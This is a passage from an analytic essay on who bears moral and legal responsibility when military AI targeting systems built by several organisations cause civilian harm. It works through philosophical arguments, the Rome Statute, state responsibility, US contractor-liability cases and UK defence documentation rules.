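
For a military system built by several organisations, the two problems can be combined into one argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it.
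2. When many organisations build and use a system, no one has enough of both.
3. So no one deserves blame for the harm.
4. But someone should be answerable for it.

The flour lorry case seems to fit. The commander could have stopped the attack but did not know the detector's error rates, and the developer who knew those rates had no say in the attack.

One weakness is that the argument depends on what people knew. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He argues that an executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, if mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when a drilling crew has strong reasons to hurry. By this standard, people at Central Command could not excuse themselves by saying they were unaware of the analyst's note on the Minab school if they knew that the target database contained old entries.

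An officer who never thought to make a necessary check can plausibly still be blamed, because accepting authority over strikes means accepting a standard of attention, as taking the wheel does for a driver. A sceptic can answer that blame requires knowledge, so there must have been some earlier moment when the officer knew that a check was needed and decided to skip it. Careless people seldom realise they are being careless, so often there was no such moment. But this reasoning would also excuse a driver who never thinks to look in the mirror. The standard still has to be one that the person could have met, so it is lower for an operator than for the people who designed her training.

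Hindsight is a bigger problem in practice. After an accident the missing fact looks obvious, and people forget how many other facts were missing at the time. A fair judge would consider which questions a competent person in that job would have asked in the time available, without knowing the outcome.

### Control before the attack

People who lack control at the moment of an attack may have had it earlier. The developer chose the training data, the integrator decided what the screen would show, and the commander decided to use the system.

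Sparrow expects this reply and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue the opposite, that people who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is likewise responsible if the learner crashes.

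Wood (2024) also thinks that somebody will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke assigns responsibility through the chain of command, which already distributes it among decision-makers at different levels.

These replies deal with control better than with knowledge. Kony knew what he was doing, but a commander may not. If an integrator has wrongly assured him in writing that a detector works in towns, he has full control over whether to use it but has been misled about what it will do. Himmelreich, who also defends holding commanders responsible, sets the question of knowledge aside. He limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice, where deploying the weapon risks harm and holding it back does not, but in war holding a weapon back often carries risks too.

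For most systems in use today, then, missing information is a more serious obstacle to assigning blame than the machine's autonomy. Matthias and Sparrow themselves suggest a remedy. Sparrow writes that if the makers have told buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. Matthias gives the operating manual much the same role. It follows that a maker who knows of a limit and conceals it keeps at least part of the responsibility. A maker also should not be able to escape responsibility by disclosing a limit only in small print. The developer of the flour-lorry detector, for example, did describe its test set, but in an appendix that the legal adviser never saw and might not have understood.

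Another excuse for suppliers is that somebody else would have done the work, which is true in Maven's case. When Google left, Palantir took over, and when the Pentagon dropped Claude, it had ChatGPT and Grok. Thompson points out that if this excuse worked for one contributor, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible for anything a replacement could have done. A replaceable company could have changed less by refusing, but it still did the work.

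### Can a group be to blame?

Even if no single person deserves blame, an organisation might. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, which he calls a "problem of no hands". Voting can produce such cases. Suppose a board of three must approve a detector if it meets all three conditions: it is accurate enough, its display is clear and its operators are trained. The board votes on each condition separately.

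| Member | Accurate enough? | Display clear? | Operators trained? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board, by majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The board approves a detector that all three members think it should reject. The decision belongs to the board, and no member can be blamed for favouring it, but each can be blamed for letting it stand. Each member could see the result and object to it, and each had accepted a voting rule that could produce it. The example supports *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), which argues that it is too quick to conclude in such cases that no individual is to blame.

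It is easier to blame a board, a company or a military command than a loose group of organisations, because such a body can reach decisions, give reasons for them and change how it works. The Defense Intelligence Agency, Palantir and Central Command had no common procedure for deciding whether the building in Minab was a school. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots*, considers the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and the companies that supply them. He thinks people may hold such a group responsible before it is able to act as one, but only if doing so pushes it towards acquiring that ability. Parents sometimes treat a child in this way, but they have someone to talk to. Blame aimed at a whole network may reach nobody who can reorganise it, so it is probably better to blame the defence ministry, which signs the contracts and could require the companies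 to work together.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by a teacher of military ethics at the US Naval Academy, proposes that institutions divide the consequences of a mistaken killing among those involved. In its example, a drone clearing a room mistakes someone for a combatant and kills them before its commander can intervene. It would be unfair to hold the commander solely responsible. Instead, the company might pay compensation and the commander might lose a promotion, while other people might face criminal charges or public criticism.

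To decide who should face which consequence, the author borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing which position they will hold. Someone who might be either a company executive or a young lieutenant would not choose rules that favour executives over lieutenants. But everyone behind this veil belongs to the defence system, which leaves out the person in the room. Civilians who might be killed should be behind the veil too, and they would probably care more about preventing the next mistake than about how fairly the consequences were divided between officers and companies. The author similarly complains that the computer simulations consultants used to develop tactics contained no civilians.

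The proposal also changes the question from who deserves blame to who should bear which consequences, and a person can bear a consequence without deserving blame. The same is true of Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. The families of the dead would then have someone to question. But volunteering would not make that person guilty, and Thompson warns that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

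Critics of group responsibility worry that it erodes individual responsibility and is unjust to members who did not cause the harm (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Collective Responsibility*). A large fine on a software company would hurt employees who had never worked on its military products. This harm matters, but punishing an individual can also hurt innocent people, such as a prisoner's children.

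The more serious danger is that individuals will escape responsibility. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which decided not to assign individual blame. The commissioners wrote that "Information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", without identifying who should have done either, so anyone trying to reorganise the agencies could not tell which jobs to change. One of the commission's leaders later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Naming people can therefore put an inquiry at risk, though the Nimrod review did name individuals. Thompson thinks investigators must find out who made which decision, even if they do not publish the names.

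Thompson also admits that the individual faults, added together, often seem small beside the harm. He suggests that organisations prepare for future failures by giving particular people the job of finding structural defects, with the authority to correct them or recommend changes. If these people neglect the job and a disaster follows, it will be clear whom to blame. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is hard because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it.

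### Harms that are nobody's fault

Some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with a bridge. The engineer must build it to the required standard, an inspector checks it, and drivers must obey the posted weight limit. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if rain expected only once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

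The risk of an accident of this sort can be known in advance. A bridge that stands for 100 years has about a 28 per cent chance of meeting a once-in-300-years flood (1 − (299 ÷ 300)¹⁰⁰). The builders accept that risk, and the question is whether accepting it was reasonable.

Such a risk is harder to justify with weapons. People who drive over a bridge benefit from it, but civilians beside an enemy depot never agreed to the danger and may gain nothing from the attack. Simpson and Müller accept that the risks must be distributed fairly, and want governments to regulate the weapons for that reason. The bridge also had a sign stating its limit, whereas nobody had told the Patriot crew at Dhahran the limit they exceeded, so their position was more like that of a driver on an unmarked bridge.

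Telling an accident from a fault may require records of many other cases. Simpson and Müller discuss mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, a single patient who hallucinates does not show whether the drug exceeds that rate, so someone has to track the other patients. Similarly, one mistaken strike does not show whether a detector makes more errors than it should. A command that keeps no record of its detector's errors has little basis for calling any of them an acceptable accident.

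Neither Matthias nor Sparrow denies that accidents happen. Matthias describes a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He thinks nobody is responsible and society should bear the loss. Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

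Someone should be answerable for every civilian death, and the government whose forces carried out the attack nearly always can be. It can investigate, publish what it finds, apologise and pay compensation even when everybody behaved reasonably. Relatives are entitled to an answer even when nobody is to blame. The remaining responsibility gap consists mostly of cases in which people should have known something and it is unclear whose job it was to find out.

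### A warning in three parts

In a hypothetical case, three firms each have a third of the information needed for a warning. A camera on a drone sends the position of a military lorry to a weapon circling overhead, and the weapon attacks the vehicle nearest that position. The lorry is travelling at 10 metres a second, and a bus full of civilians is following 80 metres behind at the same speed.

The makers of the camera, the radio and the tracking software each know that their own product can add a delay of 1.5 seconds. The camera does so in hot weather, the radio when the network is busy, and the software when many vehicles are in view. Each firm has checked that its own delay does no harm.

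| Delays at once | Total delay (seconds) | Distance of lorry from reported position (metres) | Distance of bus (metres) | Vehicle attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 15 | 65 | Lorry |
| Two | 3.0 | 30 | 50 | Lorry |
| All three | 4.5 | 45 | 35 | Bus |

The weapon hits the bus on a hot day, when the network is busy and the road is crowded. Two of the firms could have shared everything they knew and still found nothing wrong. No person or office had all of the three firms' knowledge, so nobody could have acted on it, even if the firms together could be said to have known of the danger.

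A firm that knows of a danger has a duty to warn the people at risk or those who can prevent it. Meeting that duty would not have saved the passengers, because none of the three firms knew of a danger. The duty also has to cover ordinary facts that other people may need to combine with their own, such as delays, error rates and the conditions in which a part works badly. In this case, each firm could have met this wider duty by adding one line to a document.

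The duty to share information cannot extend to telling everyone everything. The Army's NGC2 network has more than 40 applications, and even 40 make 9,880 possible groups of three. If every supplier told every other supplier all it knew, nobody would have time to read it. Each firm should instead inform whoever joins the parts together, and point out the facts most likely to affect other parts. Secrecy is only a partial excuse for withholding information, because a firm can disclose a delay of 1.5 seconds without revealing how its camera works. A vague message, such as the Patriot office's warning about long runs, does not fulfil the duty.

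The duty to ask falls mainly on the integrator, since only the integrator can see that the delays add up. It could have asked each firm for the longest delay its part might add and the conditions that caused it. The three delays would have totalled 4.5 seconds, and a test with two vehicles on a road would have revealed the rest. The commander has a narrower duty, to find out whether anyone has tested the weapon in conditions like those of the day.

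People can ask only about what occurs to them. No Patriot crew had any reason to ask how the computer stored one tenth of a second. Asking a supplier an open question, such as when it would not want anyone to rely on its product, partly makes up for this. A duty to ask also assumes that people are allowed to ask. A Pentagon official held it against Anthropic that one of its executives had asked how the military was using Claude. Officials who punish questions are partly to blame for what people then fail to find out.

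If the integrator never asked the three firms about delays, it bears most of the blame for the bus. The firms deserve a little, because each had some reason to think its own delay harmless. If the integrator did ask and the radio's maker said there was no delay, the radio's maker is mainly to blame. If all three firms answered honestly and the heat caused a fourth delay that nobody had seen before, the strike may have been an accident. If there was no integrator, the buyer is at fault for letting three firms' parts go into one weapon without making anyone responsible for the whole.

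A firm has a duty to disclose what it knows and an integrator has a duty to ask, and neither can excuse its own failure by pointing to the other's. Blame is not a fixed quantity, so if one party deserves more, the others do not necessarily deserve less.

### Blaming the nearest person

After the attack on the bus, the operator who activated the weapon would be the easiest person to find. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator can absorb the blame for a failure even though she had little control over what the technology did, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

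Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* describes "moral car washing", in which leaders claim that they lacked the knowledge or control to be responsible, and the blame falls on people below them. AI makes this easier by dividing a decision to kill into small technical steps, such as collecting data, classifying objects and scoring confidence. The people who perform these steps can see them as technical work, and only the operator's step looks like killing.

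Being last in the chain is a poor reason to blame an operator. Thompson notes that when people pick out one cause from many, they are partly judging what each person ought to have done. An oil executive who neglected his duties may count as a main cause of a spill even if workers on the rig contributed more to it directly. It is better to judge an operator by what she knew, how long she had and whether she could have refused. By that test, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado deserve very little blame.

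Filler would hold commanders responsible. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, because she was supposed to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler argues that, similarly, a commander who cannot explain when an AI system is reliable should not use it to kill. This is a good rule for headquarters that plan strikes days ahead. But a commander may have no way to examine a model whose developer keeps the test results secret, whereas a captain can inspect her ship and train her officers. Filler also holds developers responsible for limitations they could foresee. Without that part of the rule, commanders would take the blame for failures they had little control over.

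Operators can still be at fault. An operator who has an hour to spare, doubts what is on the screen and approves the strike anyway has done something wrong, no matter what the supplier left out of the manual. The case of the officer who accepted Maven's detections in quick succession is less clear. He could have slowed down, but whoever decided how many targets his cell should process in a day made that difficult and should share responsibility with him.

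Blaming the wrong person is unfair and can leave the danger in place. If the command dismissed the operator who hit the bus and did nothing else, her replacement would use a weapon with the same three delays.

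## Legal liability of commanders, states and contractors

The operator who hit the bus could face trial for a war crime, the passengers' government could bring a claim against the operator's government, and the passengers' families could sue the three firms whose delays added up. These three routes have different rules about what someone must have known. The rules also influence people long before any trial, because those who may have to answer for what they knew have a reason to be careful about what they read, write down and pass on.

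### War crimes and intent

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Prosecutors normally have to prove both intent and knowledge, so carelessness or risk-taking is usually not enough.

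Nobody in the flour lorry case meets this standard, because the people behind the attack believed the lorry was military and the developer did not know anyone would use its detector in that town. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, point out that the argument in such cases is about whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake.

Giving the commander the true figure would change his legal position. If he knows that only 49 per cent of flags in the town are right, he knows that a single flagged lorry is about as likely to be civilian as military. But if he attacks 20 flagged vehicles, the chance that all of them are military is less than one in a million (0.49²⁰), so he can be practically certain of hitting civilians. A court might not accept this as knowledge that any particular lorry was civilian, and charges usually concern particular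 attacks. But a report containing the figure would be much more damaging evidence against him if he had read it than if it had never reached him, so staff who want to protect him have a reason not to send it.

### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. Liability is harder to establish for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

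Under the "should have known" standard, ignorance is a poor defence for a military commander. Scharf and Bazzy interpret the standard as including a duty to seek reasonably available information and not to rely unreasonably on subordinates' assurances. When a subordinate is committing crimes, the standard also encourages people to pass information on. A junior officer who reports the crimes in writing has done her part, and her superior then has to act.

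Article 28 makes a commander liable only for crimes committed by people under his control. If knowledge is so divided that none of them has the necessary intent, there is no crime for him to prevent. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts that would have shown them that their target list was out of date, but not that an analyst or a missile crew was about to commit a war crime. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander who approved the strike with committing the crime himself, but they would have to prove his own intent.

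### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy, a law professor and a law student at Case Western Reserve University, want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders traditionally have to train their subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing it to comply with the law, testing that it does and correcting its errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring it in use and being able to stop it. Since nobody can punish a program, discipline would fall on the people responsible for it.

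Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled militants. Anyone above a threshold, which changed over time, became a possible target. Analysts reportedly often spent 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the person was male. Scharf and Bazzy argue that by that stage, much of the real discretion had moved to whoever chose the threshold and the training data. Citing research by the legal scholar Marta Bo and colleagues, they say such people in effect take part in targeting, however far they are from the fighting.

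This approach is attractive because it would apply the "should have known" standard to the people best placed to find things out. For example, a procurement officer who never asked for a detector's test results could not argue in defence that nobody had sent them.

But calling software a subordinate does not make its mistake a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, and they cite the lawyer Guido Acquaviva's point that Article 28 was written with human subordinates in mind. If a court treated the software's mistake as a crime, it could convict a commander of a war crime that no human intended. Scharf and Bazzy say judges could adapt the existing law without a new treaty. But the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Although that rule covers the definition of crimes and not who is responsible for them, any defence lawyer would invoke the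 same principle.

Control is another obstacle, since Anthropic's engineers, for example, had influence over Claude but nothing like command of it once it was on Pentagon systems. Most developers are also civilians, so the higher standard for civilian superiors would apply unless a court found that they were effectively acting as military commanders, which is hard to say of someone who wrote code years earlier. Under that higher standard, a company that had never tested its product would face little risk of liability, because it would have had no clear information to disregard.

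Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that it is hard to prove what a commander should have known about software that its designers cannot fully explain, and that the software may have changed by the time investigators examine it.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose convicting people as accessories. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes in the village of Bogoro, because he had knowingly supplied weapons and support to the attackers. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable if they knowingly help to create or use a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely. They say this would remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

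The effect on engineers would depend on which version of the paper's test a court adopted. The paper mostly refers to knowing contributions, and under that test an engineer who never looked for faults would be safe from liability. Elsewhere it includes people who "should have known", which would remove the incentive not to look. But that version covers situations very different from Katanga's case, because he knew that the men he armed were likely to commit crimes, whereas an engineer improving a vehicle detector usually has no such knowledge.

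Some scholars would go further and impose strict liability, under which prosecutors need not prove a guilty state of mind. Ignorance would no longer be a defence, but an engineer who had reported every fault would be as guilty as one who had hidden them. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because international law treats moral fault as essential to serious crimes, and because states would have to amend the Rome Statute.

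The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so American authorities would most likely have to bring any prosecution of an American officer.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributed to it breaches one of its obligations. Boutin applies this rule to AI in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. Whatever members of the armed forces do in their official capacity is attributed to the state, even if they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that any of them was at fault or meant to break the law, unless the rule breached requires it, as the ban on genocide does.

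This route therefore doesn't require a guilty individual. The official who bought the lorry detector, the operator, the legal adviser and the commander all acted for the same state, so the driver's government would not have to decide which of them to blame.

Boutin thinks that some human conduct must have contributed to the breach. Other scholars find the question simpler, since everything an army does officially is the state's conduct, with or without AI. When the operator had no real influence, Boutin looks to earlier decisions. If an air defence system fires in automatic mode, the relevant conduct is deciding to switch it on and setting its limits. If software recommends targets faster than anyone can assess them, the relevant conduct may be the decision to adopt the software. She concludes that the responsibility gap philosophers describe does not exist for states.

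Whether there was a breach still depends partly on what people knew. The duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible, so a reasonable mistake may break no rule. But it is harder for a state to plead ignorance than for its officers. A planner at Central Command could say that she had no way of seeing the analyst's note about the school in Minab, but the United States can hardly say that about a note in its own files. It is not settled how far the knowledge of different officials can be added together, but the duty to use available information would mean little if agencies could avoid it by not connecting their databases.

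A private supplier's knowledge does not count as the state's knowledge in the same way. Boutin addresses this through duties that apply while a state develops or buys a system. States must ensure respect for humanitarian law and, if they are parties to Additional Protocol I, review new weapons. She argues that they must therefore design legal requirements into military AI from the start, which she calls "compliance-by-design". When they buy from a company, they must test the product and diligently ask the company for information. If a system cannot be made to comply, they must stop developing it or restore enough human involvement. A state can breach these duties before anyone is hurt, because responsibility does not require damage.

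Boutin writes that "Wilful blindness is not an excuse", even where there is secrecy or technical complexity. On her view, a ministry that accepted a licence without access to the test results could not use the licence as a defence. Of the three routes, this one gives the buyer the clearest legal reason to ask questions.

A state that helps an ally can have a legal incentive not to learn about the ally's mistakes. Suppose one member of a coalition sends another a list of possible targets, and the second attacks them without checking. Under the general rule on assisting another state's wrongdoing, the state that sent the list is responsible only if it actually knows what its partner is doing. Boutin argues that the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law goes further and covers what that state should have known.

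Enforcement is the main weakness of state liability. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and immunity usually prevents one country's courts from judging what another's armed forces did. Victims' families generally have to rely on their own government to take up their case.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The governments settled in 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, before the court had ruled on who was responsible. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

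When a state pays compensation, the money comes from the treasury, so the office that failed to pass on a warning may never notice the payment. An official investigation also gives the other side evidence, so a government has a reason to withhold findings that its own forces could learn from.

### The government contractor defence

Companies do not share the state's immunity, but the U.S. Supreme Court gave military suppliers a separate defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, over the escape hatch. It opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and other equipment obstructed the handle.

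A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court agreed that suppliers have a defence against claims about the design of military equipment, and sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify how it had applied it. A supplier has to show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
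3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. It added that suppliers would pass the cost of damages on to the government through higher prices. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the design feature in question. Without the third, the Court said, the defence would give manufacturers "some incentive" to withhold what they knew about risks, because disclosure might lose them the contract and withholding the information would bring no liability.

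| What the supplier knew and did | Is the warning condition met? |
|---|---|
| Knew of the danger and warned the government | Yes |
| Knew of the danger, which the government did not, and kept quiet | No |
| Knew of the danger, but so did the government | Yes |
| Never tested for the danger and did not know of it | Yes |

The last row shows how the defence can discourage testing. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that it would cover even a blatant defect "so long as the contractor missed it". Suppose a company is deciding whether to test its vehicle detector at dusk. If it skips the test, it keeps both the contract and the defence. A test that finds nothing wrong doesn't improve its legal position, and a test that finds a fault forces it either to report the fault and risk the contract, or to hide it and lose the defence.

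So the condition encourages suppliers to disclose the dangers they have found, but gives them a reason not to look for more. Suppliers do have other reasons to look. Engineers have to test a product to make it work at all, and an army is unlikely to buy again from a company whose equipment keeps failing. These reasons are weakest for rare faults that appear only in unusual conditions, because a product with such faults can pass the buyer's tests and sell well without anyone finding them. Learned models are likely to have many such faults.

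The Supreme Court rejected a stricter rule that would have required any supplier with more than a minimal part in the design to warn the government of the risks and tell it about any alternative designs the supplier reasonably knew of. The majority thought this would discourage suppliers from helping with design, because they could be liable for any defect they missed. A milder rule could require a supplier to report whatever a reasonable programme of testing would have revealed. Suppliers would then have no legal advantage in avoiding tests, though juries would have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

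The warning condition is also harder to apply when several companies are involved, because a developer may tell the integrator about a fault and the integrator may not tell the government. *Boyle* does not settle whether a description buried in an appendix, like that of the lorry detector's test set, would count as a warning.

Some AI suppliers may not qualify for the defence. The majority gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the manufacturer is not protected. A language model sold to the military under an ordinary commercial licence looks like a similar case. Its supplier would then face ordinary negligence law, which generally covers dangers it ought to have discovered as well as those it knew about, so it would have more reason to test the model.

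### Suits over combat

Relatives of some of those killed on Flight 655 also sued the United States in American courts over the way the crew had operated the Vincennes. They sued companies including General Electric and RCA over alleged design defects in Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992).

Congress lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime. The Ninth Circuit held that this exception covered the undeclared fighting in the Gulf, whether the Navy had chosen its target "wisely or foolishly". In its view, forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to people they are authorised to use force against. It held that the exception also barred the claims against the makers of Aegis, even though these companies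 had no immunity of their own.

This protection applies whether or not the supplier warned of faults it knew about. If a maker of Aegis had known of a fault and told nobody, it would have been as safe from the families' claims as a maker that had reported everything. The threat of such claims therefore gave suppliers no reason to disclose faults in equipment used in combat, where a concealed fault can do the most harm.

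The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) has since narrowed what contractors can claim. Fluor worked for the Army at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where its subcontractor employed Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative. In 2016 Nayeb made a bomb on the base, using tools he did not need for his job, and walked around unescorted for nearly an hour before setting it off. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including an American soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army found Fluor's poor supervision mainly responsible.

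Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combatant activities under military command. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court revived it, six to three, holding that federal law did not protect Fluor from liability for conduct the government had neither ordered nor authorised. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that contractors now escape such claims only when their conduct can be considered the government's own. It adds that the decision overrides earlier rulings by other appeals courts, including the D.C. Circuit.

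*Hencely* makes the protection for weapon makers less secure, although the case did not concern AI or equipment and the majority did not mention *Koohi*. A company in the position of the Aegis manufacturers could still argue that the Navy made the decision to fire. The families could reply that the Navy never ordered a defective design. A court might also distinguish the two cases because Hencely was an American soldier, whereas American forces had fired on the victims in *Koohi*.

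Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that the trial would put military decisions before a jury. Fluor was likely to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders to prove it. A suit over targeting software could make this problem worse, because the best evidence of what the software did would probably be classified records that its supplier had never seen. A supplier that might be sued would have a new reason to ask the military to share those records, or at least preserve them.

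The decision also gives more weight to what contracts require. If a contract obliges a supplier to report every serious error within a week of finding it, a supplier that keeps quiet is disobeying the government, much as Fluor allegedly did, and could hardly argue that the military chose the silence. The supplier has a better argument if the contract does not mention reporting. A defence ministry could therefore give suppliers a legal reason to disclose errors by requiring it in the contract, though suppliers may resist such clauses or charge for them. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider how they handle risk and set prices.

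Congress could still change the rule. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including a law that would protect only contractors following specific government orders and one that would protect contractors in combat even if they had broken their contracts. Under the second, a supplier that hid a fault its contract required it to report could again be protected from lawsuits by people its product injured.

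## Ways of making organisations share what they know

A contract can oblige a supplier to report errors, but somebody still has to decide what a report should contain, who should get it and how the recipient should respond. Armed forces and researchers have proposed many procedures for this, some for use before a system goes into service and others for afterwards, but few people have measured how well they work.

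### Writing limits down before use

The obvious remedy for an unstated assumption is to write it down and hand it over with the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) makes this compulsory for AI projects in British defence. Teams must define each AI component's operating limits and pass them on to the operators and to whoever is accountable for the risk. When the ministry buys a robot or vehicle designed for civilian use, the team must also work out how military use will differ and test whether the AI performs worse in military use. If the US Army had made a similar comparison before sending Patriot to the Gulf, it might have noticed that crews would no longer be moving every few hours.

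A list of limits is not much use to an operator unless it tells her what to do. Take the image detector that mistakes water tankers for fuel tankers in low light. A useful entry in its handover documents might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The detector labels some water tankers as fuel tankers |
| When | In low light, such as the hour before sunset |
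| How often | 30 of 100 water tankers in test footage at dusk, against 2 of 100 in daylight |
| Not tested | Night footage, snow, thermal cameras |
| What the operator sees | An ordinary "fuel tanker" label with no warning |
| What to do | From an hour before sunset to an hour after sunrise, never nominate a tanker on the label alone. Find a second source, such as footage of where it filled up |
| Applies to | Version 4.2 with the present camera. Test again if either changes |
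| Owner | A named officer in the targeting cell and a named deputy, with a phone number that someone answers at night |
| New cases | Save the footage and tell the owner, who sends the developer a description without the secret details |

The developer can fill in the first four rows, the integrator knows what appears on the screen, and only the command can name the owner. The three have to talk to each other to complete the entry, and an empty row shows who has not yet contributed. A legal adviser could also follow the entry, but could not be expected to follow the appendix describing the flour-lorry detector's test set.

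Organisations also need to record warnings where people will look for them later. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, requires each programme to keep a hazard tracking system. For every hazard, the programme records the accident that could follow, how severe and how likely it would be, what engineers are doing about it, whether anyone has checked that their measures work, and who accepted the remaining risk. The greater the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it, and a user representative must agree before anyone accepts a risk at either of the two highest levels. The tracking system mainly remedies coordination failures, because it makes it easy to see when nobody has dealt with a hazard.

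But the list covers only what one programme knows. The maker of a drone boat and the maker of its autonomy software could each keep a careful list that doesn't mention towlines. The list also helps only if people read it. The reports for the Nimrod's safety case listed the fire hazard as open, and the people responsible for checking them signed anyway.

Some tasks are missed because they fall between two stages of a system's life, such as testing a model that the supplier has replaced after the testers finished. Lifecycle frameworks set out what has to happen at every stage, from the first plan to retirement. JSP 936 is partly a lifecycle framework, and the ministry has since added a handbook arranged in the same way, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In 2024 the IEEE Standards Association published a framework for defence systems that concentrates on the decisions people make at each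 stage. Such a framework would specify that a replacement model needs testing, but someone would still have to assign the job.

### A senior officer in each organisation

JSP 936 also tries to ensure that someone remains responsible for a system when one organisation passes it to another. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves, for example from a laboratory to the Army, the officer handing it over must make sure the receiving organisation has proper arrangements for accountability, and the officer receiving it must understand and accept the risk.

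Under the directive, a project with a minor or moderate ethical risk needs approval only from its own organisation. A project with a severe or critical risk goes to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to a minister. But teams rate the risk on the assumption that the planned safeguards are in place and working. A team that expects operators to catch a detector's mistakes can give the project a low rating and avoid senior scrutiny, even if nobody has tested whether they can. The US Army also assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch Patriot's mistakes.

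The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 organisations had nominated an officer by October 2025, and describes the whole effort as at a "formative stage". The officers set up the arrangements under which other people test systems and vouch for individual ones, rather than doing so themselves. Some rely on experts who help them alongside their normal jobs. The ministry expects more systems to move from research teams to operational units, and several organisations are setting up groups to coordinate this. The report draws on the officers' own statements, so it is better evidence that organisations have appointed officers than that the officers catch mistakes.

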